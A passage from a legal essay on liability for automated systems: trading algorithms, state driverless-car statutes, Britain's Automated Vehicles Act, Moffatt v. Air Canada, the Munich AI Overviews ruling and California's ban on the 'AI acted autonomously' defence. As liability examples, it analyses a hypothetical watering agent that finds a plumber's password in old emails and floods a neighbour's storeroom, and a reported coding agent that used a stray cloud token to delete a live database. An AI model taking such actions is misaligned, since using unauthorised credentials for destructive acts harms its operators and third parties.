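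Registration gives investigators the name of someone who was supposed to understand the strategy and the market rules, and whom FINRA can discipline. It does not make the designer liable for trading losses. It would not have applied to Park, because he designed software for trading futures and FINRA regulates securities brokers. For a system that learns its own strategy, it makes sense to register the person in charge of training it. That person may be unable to explain why the system offered a particular price, but can say what it was rewarded for, how the firm tested it, and who decided to use it.

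### A bad trade by ALGO417

A transaction report can name an algorithm as the decision-maker without making it answerable for the trade. Suppose ALGO417's data feed fails, and it sells a client's shares, worth 2 million euros, for 1.5 million. The report names ALGO417 as the decision-maker, but in law the fund manager made the decision on its client's behalf, just as if an employee had chosen to sell.

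The report contains nothing about anyone's state of mind. If the buyer had noticed the error and taken advantage of it, a court might have to ask what the buyer's staff or programmers knew. A regulator that suspected the fund manager of manipulating the market could use the designation to find the right code, and the firm's records to find the people who trained, approved and monitored it. A prosecutor who had to prove intent would need evidence about one of those people.

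The client initially bears the loss of 500,000 euros, but may recover it from the fund manager if the firm broke its contract or failed to take proper care. The regulator can fine the firm if its controls were inadequate, and can penalise it separately if it left field 57 blank. An employee might lose her job or face disciplinary proceedings. The firm may be using ALGO417 again the next morning, once somebody has repaired the data feed.

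## Driving systems that the law calls the driver

Nobody expects ALGO417 to obey the rules that require a firm to report its name. Traffic law is different, because much of it consists of instructions to a driver. A driver must hold a licence, stop at red lights, and stay at the scene after hitting someone. If a driver breaks a rule, a police officer writes the driver's name on a ticket. But an automated driving system, the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, can run a red light with nobody in the driver's seat.

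In the autumn of 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn in front of them but could do little about it. The Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) quotes the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) as explaining that a ticket for bad driving had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence.

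Parking tickets don't raise this problem, because they go to the vehicle's registered owner regardless of who parked it. Waymo's cars received 4,178 of them in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines totaled $957,008, or about $115 each.

### Why traffic law needs an operator

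Software can perform some of a driver's duties, such as stopping at a red light. It can't take a driving test, so several American states declare it licensed. A driver who hits someone must also give her name and help the injured person, which an empty car cannot do, so legislators have to write separate rules for these duties. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Texas, United States*, a guide by the law firm CMS, lists a section of the Texas code on duties after a collision involving an automated vehicle.

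The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, an amendment has deemed this requirement satisfied while a car is using an automated driving system that complies with national law and technical rules. The amendment doesn't specify who the driver is, so each country must still decide who answers for the car.

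In February 2016, the US federal road safety agency, NHTSA, told Google that for a car designed to have no human driver, it would interpret "driver" in the federal vehicle standards as the driving system. The agency thought it reasonable to look for "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". Those standards govern how companies build cars, for example by requiring that a warning light be visible to the driver, so the agency didn't need to decide whether a computer could pay a fine. A state that adopts the same interpretation in its traffic code has to decide who pays the fines for violations.

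### Five states' answers

Texas has tried two approaches, one of them in the Texas Transportation Code's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* (2017). Under that section, the owner of the driving system was "considered the operator" while the system was engaged, even if the owner was nowhere near the car. The law also treated the system itself as licensed.

It was unclear who owned the system. A car buyer owns the computer inside the car but usually only licenses the software, so the operator might have been the buyer or the company that wrote the code. A company running its own software in its own cars was the operator either way. The clause applied "solely" to compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws, so an injured person could not use it to treat the owner as the driver in a claim for compensation.

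The legislature replaced this rule, effective 1 September 2025. Under the Texas Transportation Code's *Vehicle Operators* (2025), "the automated driving system is the operator of the vehicle". Any ticket goes to the vehicle's owner or, if the vehicle runs under a state authorisation, to the authorisation holder. This is closer to the facts than the 2017 clause, because the system does steer. But the system cannot receive a ticket, so the legislature also had to specify who would.

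Bentham's technique of paraphrase works on this clause for tickets but not for injuries. "The system ran a red light" can be rewritten as "the authorisation holder gets the ticket", and every consequence then belongs to a person. Nothing in the two sentences assigns injuries to anyone. The old clause made the system the operator "solely" for traffic compliance, but the new one makes it the operator for purposes "including" traffic compliance. A car owner sued for negligent driving could therefore argue that the system was the driver in that lawsuit too.

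South Dakota's legislature was more explicit about who takes the blame. Under the South Dakota Codified Laws' *Automated driving system* (2024), the system is the driver and operator for assessing compliance with traffic law. It is licensed, and it must "satisfy electronically all physical acts" required of a driver. But the vehicle's violations "must be imputed" to its owner, "who may be charged and convicted".

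This arrangement is reasonable for a robotaxi company, but harsh on a retired teacher who bought a self-driving car, read the manual and was looking out of the window when the car ran a red light. He can't inspect or correct the software, so he could avoid further convictions only by driving the car himself or selling it.

The clause also leaves unclear what state of mind the teacher must have had. A prosecutor usually needn't prove one for running a red light, but reckless driving requires that the driver disregarded danger. South Dakota's law imputes the vehicle's "failure to comply" to the owner without mentioning knowledge or recklessness. The better reading is that a prosecutor would have to prove that the teacher himself was reckless, perhaps because he kept using the car when he knew it had already run several red lights.

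Tennessee's 2017 clause, reproduced in Pocket Law's *Liability for Accidents Involving an Ads-Operated Vehicle*, treats the driving system as the driver for traffic violations and also when a court determines the liability of the vehicle's owner or lessee for death, injury or property damage. This applies only if the system is fully engaged and "operated reasonably and in compliance with manufacturer instructions and warnings". The same section leaves product liability law and the common law unchanged.

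The main effect is to protect careful owners. A victim cannot claim that the owner drove badly, because legally the owner wasn't driving. Tennessee law gives the victim no substitute defendant, and the statutory section has no rule on who receives a ticket that would otherwise go to the driver.

Alabama's 2019 statute, in Pocket Law's *Automated Commercial Vehicles* (2019), treats the owner of an automated truck or other commercial vehicle as its operator for traffic law purposes, or the lessee if the vehicle is leased or rented. A haulage firm that leases a self-driving truck would answer for the truck's speeding even if another company wrote and updates the software.

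Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, passed its statute in 2021. It treats the system as the driver for traffic law purposes. Before anyone runs a car without a human driver, though, a person or company must file a statement with the state acknowledging that it may receive the tickets, so the police know in advance who has volunteered to receive them. When the owner is a private buyer, this seems better than South Dakota's rule, since the company that files the statement is more likely to understand the software.

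| Law | Who is the operator | Who receives the ticket | Who pays for injury | Who can be convicted of a traffic offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2017 | The driving system's owner | Presumably the system's owner | Left to general law | Presumably the system's owner |
| Texas, since September 2025 | The driving system | The vehicle's owner or the authorisation holder | Left to general law | Presumably whoever receives the ticket |
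| South Dakota, 2024 | The driving system | The vehicle's owner | Left to general law | The vehicle's owner |
| Tennessee, 2017 | The driving system, if used properly | Not stated | Left to general law, but a careful owner does not count as the driver | Not stated |
| Alabama, 2019 (commercial vehicles) | The vehicle's owner or lessee | The owner or lessee | Left to general law | The owner or lessee |
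| Arizona, 2021 (no human driver) | The driving system | Whoever filed the statement | Left to general law | Whoever filed the statement |

All six laws contain almost nothing about injuries. A legislature can define who the operator is and direct traffic tickets to an appropriate party without helping the person the car hit.

### Laws that name a company

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it may drive itself, and each authorised car needs an "authorised self-driving entity". This is a company, normally the manufacturer or software developer, that takes responsibility for whether the car keeps driving safely and legally. It must have enough money and a good reputation. The Act, which follows a 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, does not call the software a driver.

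Under the Act, a car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. This test does not require treating the software as a person or the company as the driver. An infraction is not a conviction, but regulators can respond by ordering the company to fix the problem, fining it, or suspending the car's authorisation. Withholding or falsifying important safety information is a separate crime, for which both the company and individual managers can be prosecuted.

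The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the system is driving. She cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She must still be fit to drive, and she remains responsible for a driver's other duties, such as insurance. If the system asks her to take over, her immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. For a robotaxi without a user-in-charge, the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the journey.

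Nobody has the immunity until the government authorises a car. In June 2025, ministers said they planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

The Uniform Law Commission, which also wrote the electronic transactions act, had proposed something similar for American states to adopt in 2019. Under its *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, a vehicle may drive itself on public roads only if it has an "automated driving provider", a company that has declared to the state that it will answer for the vehicle's driving. A company can qualify, for example, by having played a substantial part in developing the driving system.

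The provider then takes the driver's place under the rules of the road. This act therefore does contain a legal fiction, but the party it treats as the driver is a legal person that can pay fines. The drafters deliberately left compensation for injuries to other law. The act has no legal force until a state enacts it.

#### California's notices

California's 2012 statute instead defines the operator of a driverless car as the person in the driver's seat or, if there is none, the person who causes the technology to engage. With a robotaxi, that person could be an employee in a control room or, arguably, the passenger who pressed the start button. It makes little sense to ticket either of them for a U-turn the car made.

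Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman explained in the Miami Herald's report that "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior."

The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and leaves it in the car with the registration papers. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the driving endangered others and marked the notice for priority review. A manufacturer that fails to report a notice on time may lose its permit.

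A notice carries no fine and, under the California Vehicle Code, creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. The code also lets the manufacturer dispute whether the violation happened. Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, reported that critics complained the underlying law, Assembly Bill 1777, did not specify what would happen to a company that received a notice.

The DMV's regulations of April 2026 partly answer them. Until then, the DMV's only formal power was to suspend or revoke a permit, according to a briefing for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In August 2023, after Cruise's robotaxis had blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine, the DMV had to persuade the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. The DMV can now order a company to reduce its fleet, restrict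 the areas, roads, weather or hours in which the cars run, or require a person on board. There is still no fixed penalty for a given number of notices.

It is unclear how many notices police have issued since July. The best-known sanction so far followed two incidents on freeways near San Francisco. In one, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. In the other, on 6 November, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic while they cleared debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a Waymo car edging towards a gap between the patrol cars until the officers closed it.

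The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and temporarily limited its freeway driving in other states.

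A ban like this costs a robotaxi company far more than a ticket, and it gives engineers a reason to fix the fault in every car at once, whereas fining a human driver changes at most one person's habits. But a ban depends on the DMV's judgement, and the officer at the roadside can't know whether the notice will have any effect. Local authorities will have a more direct penalty from 2028. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) describes a new law, Senate Bill 1246, that allows fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

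None of these measures compensates anyone. California deals with compensation separately. For instance, another section of the California Vehicle Code requires manufacturers to have $5 million of insurance before they test cars on public roads. Insurance ensures that there is money to pay a successful claim, but the victim still needs grounds for one.

### One crash under three laws

Suppose the retired teacher is reading a newspaper at the wheel of his self-driving car, as the manual allows. The system mistakes a red light for a reflection and drives through it. The car hits a nurse who is crossing on a green signal and breaks her leg. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $60,000. The teacher has installed every update and ignored no warnings.

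**In Tennessee**, the nurse would normally sue the driver, and the driver's insurer would pay. Here the system counts as the driver in deciding whether the teacher is liable, so the nurse can't win by proving that the car ran a red light. She would have to prove that he was careless in some other way, and he wasn't. His ordinary liability policy probably won't pay her either, because it pays when he is liable.

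Another Tennessee statute makes ownership of a car initial evidence that whoever was driving it negligently was the owner's servant, acting on the owner's business. Her lawyer might argue that the system, as the driver, is therefore the teacher's servant, and that he is vicariously liable for its driving. A court would probably reject this argument, because the clause that makes the system the driver appears designed to protect careful owners, and because a computer owes no duty of care that it could breach.

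The manufacturer is the only remaining defendant. Under Tennessee's product liability law, the nurse must prove that the system was defective or unreasonably dangerous when it left the manufacturer's control, and that this caused her injury. The manufacturer may have changed the software several times since the sale, so the parties could dispute which version to examine. If her experts charge $100,000 to analyse the system's logs and training, she would spend more than she could recover.

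If the teacher had ignored a warning to clean a camera on his car, the system would no longer count as the driver under the clause, and she could sue him for that carelessness. She is therefore better off if he was careless than if he did everything right.

**In South Dakota**, the prosecutor can charge the teacher with running the red light, because the law imputes the car's violation to him. The nurse doesn't receive the fine, but the violation could help her sue him. Courts there generally treat violating a safety statute as negligence in itself, at least when the statute was meant to protect people like the victim. She could argue that because the violation is legally the teacher's, the negligence is too. If the court agreed, she would only have to prove that the light was red and that the collision caused her injuries, and his insurer would pay the $60,000.

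The teacher's insurer would reply that the clause concerns traffic penalties, and that the legislature would have mentioned compensation if it had meant to make owners pay it. Both readings are plausible. If the insurer wins, the nurse must prove a defect, much as in Tennessee, although the teacher can still be convicted.

**In Great Britain**, once the government has authorised such cars, the nurse would claim against the teacher's insurer under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The Act makes the insurer liable when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The nurse must prove that the car was driving itself, that it caused the accident, and how much she lost. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

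The insurer could dispute "caused" in a harder case, for example if the nurse had run out from behind a van and the car had braked as well as any car could. If she were partly to blame, the insurer could pay proportionately less. But the light was red and she was on the crossing, so it would have little to dispute.

After paying the nurse, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. It then faces the same questions about logs and training data that she would face in Tennessee. But it has experts on staff, it may have 50 similar claims, and she already has her money. The teacher, as user-in-charge, has committed no offence by letting the car run the light. The regulator can investigate the authorised self-driving entity and make it correct the fault in every car of the same model.

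The 2018 insurance rule matters more to the nurse than the 2024 Act's choice of whom to call responsible. If Tennessee kept its clause naming the system as driver and added a similar insurance rule, she would do about as well there.

### Widen and Koopman's computer driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, think American law should make such claims easier without abandoning negligence. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they object to laws that treat a computer as the driver without making any person responsible for how it drives. Someone injured by a computer driver has to bring a product defect claim instead of the simple negligence claim they could bring against a human driver. Product defect claims usually require expensive experts and access to technical evidence that the manufacturer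 holds, so for many ordinary injuries no lawyer would find one worthwhile.

Their remedy is to extend the fiction with a statute that recognises a "computer driver", which would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If a court found that the same driving would have been negligent in a person, the manufacturer would pay. The title refers to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. The court would likewise judge the behaviour and ignore what produced it.

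Under this rule, the manufacturer owes the nurse $60,000 because a careful person would have stopped at the red light and the car didn't. The court doesn't need to know whether the camera, the training data or a line of code was to blame, just as a court today doesn't need to know what happened in a human driver's brain when he missed the light.

The computer driver remains a fiction, since the software can't really owe a duty. Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer for whom someone else answers, and Seng and Tan had argued that a program cannot be one. Widen and Koopman would have the legislature supply the missing wrong by declaring it in a statute that also names the person who pays for it, so no court would have to decide whether a computer can be careless.

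*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023) deals with cars that share the driving with a person. It proposes that a person whom the system asks to take over should have at least ten seconds, and longer if the situation requires it, before anyone can blame her for failing to prevent a crash. Otherwise, a manufacturer could escape liability by having the system hand back control just before the impact. If the system sounds an alarm three seconds before hitting a parked lorry, and the driver looks up from her book too late, the law would still hold the computer driver responsible for the crash, and the manufacturer would pay.

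#### Is product liability good enough?

Other scholars had already argued that existing law was adequate. Bryant Walker Smith, who drafted the uniform act, concluded in *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017) that the current system was imperfect but probably compatible with automated driving. Victims also don't always have to identify the faulty code, because American courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from the accident itself if that kind of accident ordinarily happens only when a product is defective. A crash caused by an automated car driving through a red light in clear weather seems to qualify.

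The inference is less reliable when the system did what its designers intended. Suppose the car had moved into a cyclist's path because it predicted, as trained, that she would slow down. The manufacturer would deny that anything malfunctioned and defend its design as reasonable on the whole. The cyclist would then need experts to propose a better design. Under Widen and Koopman's rule, she would only need to show that a careful driver would have waited.

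Courts might also reach the same result without a statute. In 2018, a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, sued General Motors after a collision with one of its self-driving test cars in San Francisco. He alleged that the car itself had driven negligently. General Motors accepted in its answer that the car had to use reasonable care, though a manufacturer with more at stake might not concede this. The parties settled, so no judge ruled on whether such a claim is valid.

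Companies may also settle strong claims to protect their reputations. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. Cruise settled with her for between 8 and 12 million dollars, according to press reports. The nurse with the broken leg has much less bargaining power than this pedestrian, whose terrible injury received national attention. Cruise had also lost its permit amid claims that it had misled the DMV by pausing its video of the crash before the dragging.

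#### Is a careful human the right standard?

Manufacturers have a more fundamental objection to any rule that judges each crash by human standards. A driving system avoids most of the crashes that people cause by driving drunk or distracted, but it may occasionally make a mistake that no person would. Suppose that human drivers would cause 100 injuries over a given distance and the system would cause 40, 30 of which a careful person would have avoided. The manufacturer would pay for those 30 even though its cars had prevented 60 injuries overall. If these payments raise the price of self-driving cars and keep people driving themselves, more people could be hurt.

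This is a reason to worry about how much the manufacturer would have to pay, but a weak reason to leave the 30 without compensation. A human driver who runs a red light after 40 years of safe driving still has to pay. The manufacturer can spread the cost over every car it sells, and human drivers' insurers already pay for most of the injuries that careful driving would have prevented. If the manufacturer's system causes fewer such injuries, it should have less to pay for than those insurers do.

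The human standard can also be too lenient. A car with radar might detect a child behind a hedge whom no human driver could have seen. If the car fails to brake, it has driven no worse than a careful person would have, so the computer driver has broken no duty. The child's family would have to argue that the radar or the software was defective, so the new claim makes more sense as an addition to product liability than as a replacement for it.

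Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin had gone further in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), proposing that manufacturers pay for injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles, without any inquiry into negligence or defects. The nurse and the child would both receive compensation. But the manufacturer would also pay for some accidents that neither a careful person nor a better machine could have avoided. The new system would begin only once such vehicles made up a quarter of those on the road, whereas Widen and Koopman's duty of care could apply to the first one sold.

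## The defence that the software acted on its own

Tennessee's legislature chose to protect careful car owners when it named the driving system as the driver. Most defendants have no such statute, but some have sought similar protection by arguing that the software acted on its own.

Suppose a plant nursery in California uses an AI agent to run the valves in one greenhouse and tells it to keep the seedlings watered as cheaply as possible. One night a valve jams. The AI agent searches the nursery's files, finds the password for the main water supply in an old email to a plumber, and opens the main all the way. Water runs downhill into a neighbour's storeroom and ruins carpets worth $80,000.

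If the nursery's lawyer tells the court that the software did it, he could mean that the AI agent is a separate entity that answers for itself, so the neighbour has sued the wrong party. He could also mean that the AI agent's use of the password broke the chain of causation between the nursery and the flood. Judges sometimes accept that argument when a person intervenes. If a vandal had deliberately opened the main, a judge might hold that the vandal caused the flood, even though the nursery had left the valve unlocked. Or the lawyer could mean that a careful nursery would not have foreseen that a watering program might use a plumber's password. People are generally liable in negligence only for the kinds of harm they should have foreseen.

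The separate-entity argument works only if software is something like a legal person. The causation argument requires a program's choice to count in the same way as the vandal's. If it doesn't, the AI agent's act is more like a burst pipe, which breaks the chain of causation only if it was extraordinary, and the dispute is then about foreseeability. The foreseeability argument involves no fiction, because it concerns what the people at the nursery should have expected.

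### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In a dispute over a refund, Air Canada came close to arguing that its chatbot was a separate entity. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked on the airline's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that customers who had travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for the flights there and back and applied within a week, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

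In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this a remarkable submission and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

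The famous phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, although Schneier and others quote it as the airline's own. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. That would have been a poor argument even about a human employee, because the airline would be vicariously liable for the employee's careless statements.

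The legal basis of the decision is narrow. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, and a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. The airline owed Moffatt a duty because Moffatt was its customer. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. But Air Canada had submitted no information about the kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers mentioned no evidence of how the airline had tested it. An airline that could prove months of careful testing would have a better defence, without having to call its chatbot a separate entity.

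Lawyers disagree about how much the case matters. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian lawyer's commentary, describes it as a milestone, but also as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. This seems fair, because Rivers dealt with the separate-entity argument in a single paragraph and no court has to follow him. Rivers was probably still right to reject the argument, and an airline with a better lawyer would be unlikely to have made it.

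### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear in response to a search. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, and linked it to companies with which it had no connection. One of the sources it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business.

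The publisher and an affiliated company asked for an interim injunction. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich largely granted it (LG München I, 2026). The order bars Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, and Google risks a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation.

Google said that the information came from other people's websites and that its search engine merely displayed it automatically. It did not argue that its AI system was a separate entity. German law distinguishes between someone who directly interferes with another's rights and someone who only contributes to the interference. Google argued that, as a mere contributor, it would have to act only after learning of an obvious violation.

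The judges held Google directly responsible because the overview was Google's own statement. The AI system had generated the answer with its own wording and headings, including claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence it and its algorithms, so the judges attributed the results to Google. They added that otherwise the publishers might have nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the false claims.

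Google also argued that sensible users know they should check AI answers against the links. The judges replied that a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if a reader could find the truth on an inside page. They also thought the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

The publishers did not have to prove that anyone at Google was at fault, because German law does not require fault for an order to stop an interference. Damages generally do require fault, so to claim for lost sales, the publishers would need to show at least that Google had been careless. Google could then argue that it could not have foreseen this particular error.

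The judges did consider the lack of a human mind when they weighed the publishers' reputation against Google's freedom of expression. Part of the overview was opinion, which German law protects strongly, but the judges gave that part less weight because it came from an algorithm and so expressed no person's conviction. The overview was Google's statement for the purpose of liability, but not an opinion that anyone at Google held. These two findings are consistent if attribution is a legal fiction with a limited purpose.

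*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) regards the falsehood as ordinary and the theory of liability as unusual. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google told a news site its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that the company would appeal. There seem to be no reports of a decision on the appeal yet.

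A higher court could uphold the injunction on a narrower ground. The Munich judges considered whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint. The publishers had complained on 2 February, by email and then through Google's online form. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar overview.

The broader ground could be expensive for Google. Schneier calculates 16,000 wrong summaries every second from an error rate of about 10 per cent and 5 trillion searches a year. That is too high, because not every search produces an overview. Most errors also defame nobody, but even a tiny fraction of that number would mean many potential claimants. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler whom an overview falsely identified as a sex offender, is suing Google in Ontario.

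### Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code

California's legislature banned the defence through Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The resulting statute, *California Civil Code section 1714.46* (2026), consists of a definition, the prohibition and a list of exceptions.

Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, with varying levels of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The nursery's AI agent fits this definition. A timer that opens a valve at two every morning probably doesn't, because it infers nothing, but nobody would defend a claim over a flood by arguing that a timer acted autonomously.

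Under subdivision (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that this covers the whole supply chain, from the company that trained the underlying model to the business that uses the finished product. Neither the nursery nor the software company that supplied the AI agent can use the defence, even if the nursery had little idea how the agent worked.

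Under subdivision (c), the defendant may still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and other evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The nursery can therefore try to prove that a burst pipe flooded the storeroom, that nobody could have expected what the AI agent did, or that the software company was partly to blame.

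The list of exceptions answers an objection from two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. They feared that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analysed an earlier draft without the exceptions, replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case and that defendants could still present evidence in response. The legislature then added the exceptions as subdivision (c).

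Its wording is slightly odd. An affirmative defence is an additional reason why a defendant should win, such as that the plaintiff waited too long to sue. Causation is normally part of what the plaintiff must prove, so a defendant who disputes it is just denying the claim.

The wording also doesn't settle what the nursery can argue about causation. It can't claim that the AI agent caused the flood autonomously, but it can present evidence about causation. The better reading is that it can use this evidence to prove that something else caused the flood, or that the AI agent's act was as extraordinary as a freak storm. Claiming that the AI agent made a free choice shouldn't help the nursery, because subdivision (c) would then restore the defence that subdivision (b) removes.

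### The flood as something nobody could foresee

Suppose the neighbour sues for the $80,000, and the nursery's lawyer drafts this answer: "The AI agent autonomously decided to open the main, and the nursery did not." Under subdivision (b), the judge should strike out that defence.

The lawyer then argues instead that the nursery gave the AI agent control of four greenhouse valves, and that no reasonable nursery would have foreseen that the agent would search old emails for a password and open the main. Subdivision (c) allows this argument, and the lawyer can support it with the same expert, the same log and the same account of the email search. If the jury agrees that the nursery was careful, the neighbour recovers nothing from it, which is the same result as if the judge had accepted the first answer.

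But the second answer exposes the nursery to questions that would not have mattered under the first. The neighbour's lawyer can ask why a watering program had access to the email archive. Perhaps the supplier's manual recommended a separate account with fewer permissions, or the AI agent had used somebody else's password in March and the manager had laughed about it. With this evidence, the jury could well find the nursery careless. None of this evidence would help the neighbour if autonomy were a complete defence.

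So in a negligence case, the section changes the outcome only if the defendant was careless and the judge would otherwise have accepted autonomy as an excuse. There may be very few such cases. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence, and gave Air Canada as an example of one who had failed. Baker Botts thinks the section states what courts would probably have concluded anyway. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, conceded that it would not make any plaintiff's case easier to prove.

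One area where the section could matter more is the division of fault. Suppose the neighbour also slipped in the water and broke her wrist, and a jury values her pain at $100,000. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of this kind of damages. If the jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the nursery and 40 per cent on the software company, the nursery owes her $60,000 and the company owes her $40,000. If the nursery could persuade the jury to put the 40 per cent on the AI agent instead, nobody would pay the $40,000. A bold lawyer might argue that an AI agent is an "entity" under subdivision (c), but subdivision (b) gives the judge a good reason to refuse.

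The section does not help a plaintiff who has to prove the defendant's state of mind, as the rival workshop would if it sued for deceit over the forged email. In California, the workshop owner could still answer that she knew nothing about the email. She would be arguing that the rival had failed to prove its case, not that the AI agent had acted autonomously. The section removes an excuse but does not create a liability, and the same is true of article 10 of the UNCITRAL Model Law.

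#### What a careful user should expect by now

The argument that a company could not have foreseen what its software did gets weaker as incidents become public. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one from late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a problem with its credentials while working in a test environment. It found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database.

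The neighbour's lawyer could cite this case because the nursery's AI agent also hit an obstacle, found a credential nobody had given it for the job, and used it. Courts usually look at whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable and do not require the defendant to have predicted every step. If the harm is described as an AI agent using a password it happened to find, a software company would have difficulty calling it unforeseeable after April 2026. If it is described as a watering program flooding the house next door, it was foreseeable long before AI agents existed. The nursery would want a much narrower description that included details such as the jammed valve and the plumber's email.

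A jury might still excuse the nursery, since people who grow seedlings don't necessarily read about software failures. The company that sold it the AI agent has no such excuse. The nursery also weakens its own case if its manager testifies that nobody can predict what these systems will do, because the neighbour's lawyer will ask why he connected one to the water supply.

### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

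Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he criticised the habit of describing AI agents as if they were people. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson saw this language as an attempt to shield companies from liability for what they had caused. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, Ferguson said, nobody asks, "what do we do about the tool?" PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) summarised his position that giving software the power to act does not make it responsible.

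Brinsa applies the same criticism to the word "rogue", which may describe an alarming incident but doesn't explain how the system got the power to do harm. At the nursery, the explanation would be that somebody gave a watering program access to the company's email.

Ferguson's comparison works well for a tool that does what its user wanted. It is less helpful for the flood, because nobody told the AI agent to open the main. His remark that "audit trails tell the real story" is more useful there. He meant that investigators should rely on records of what happened, not on a company's description of it. Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the AI agent had and what limits the company enforced. Ferguson announced no such rule, so this is Zweifel-Keegan's prediction of how the FTC will judge companies.

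Such logs help the neighbour if they show that the AI agent could read every email because nobody had bothered to restrict it. But if the nursery had blocked the archive and a fault in the supplier's update reopened it, logs showing this help the nursery, and the neighbour should sue the supplier. Baker Botts advises companies to keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight for their own defence.

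#### The limits of the FTC's powers

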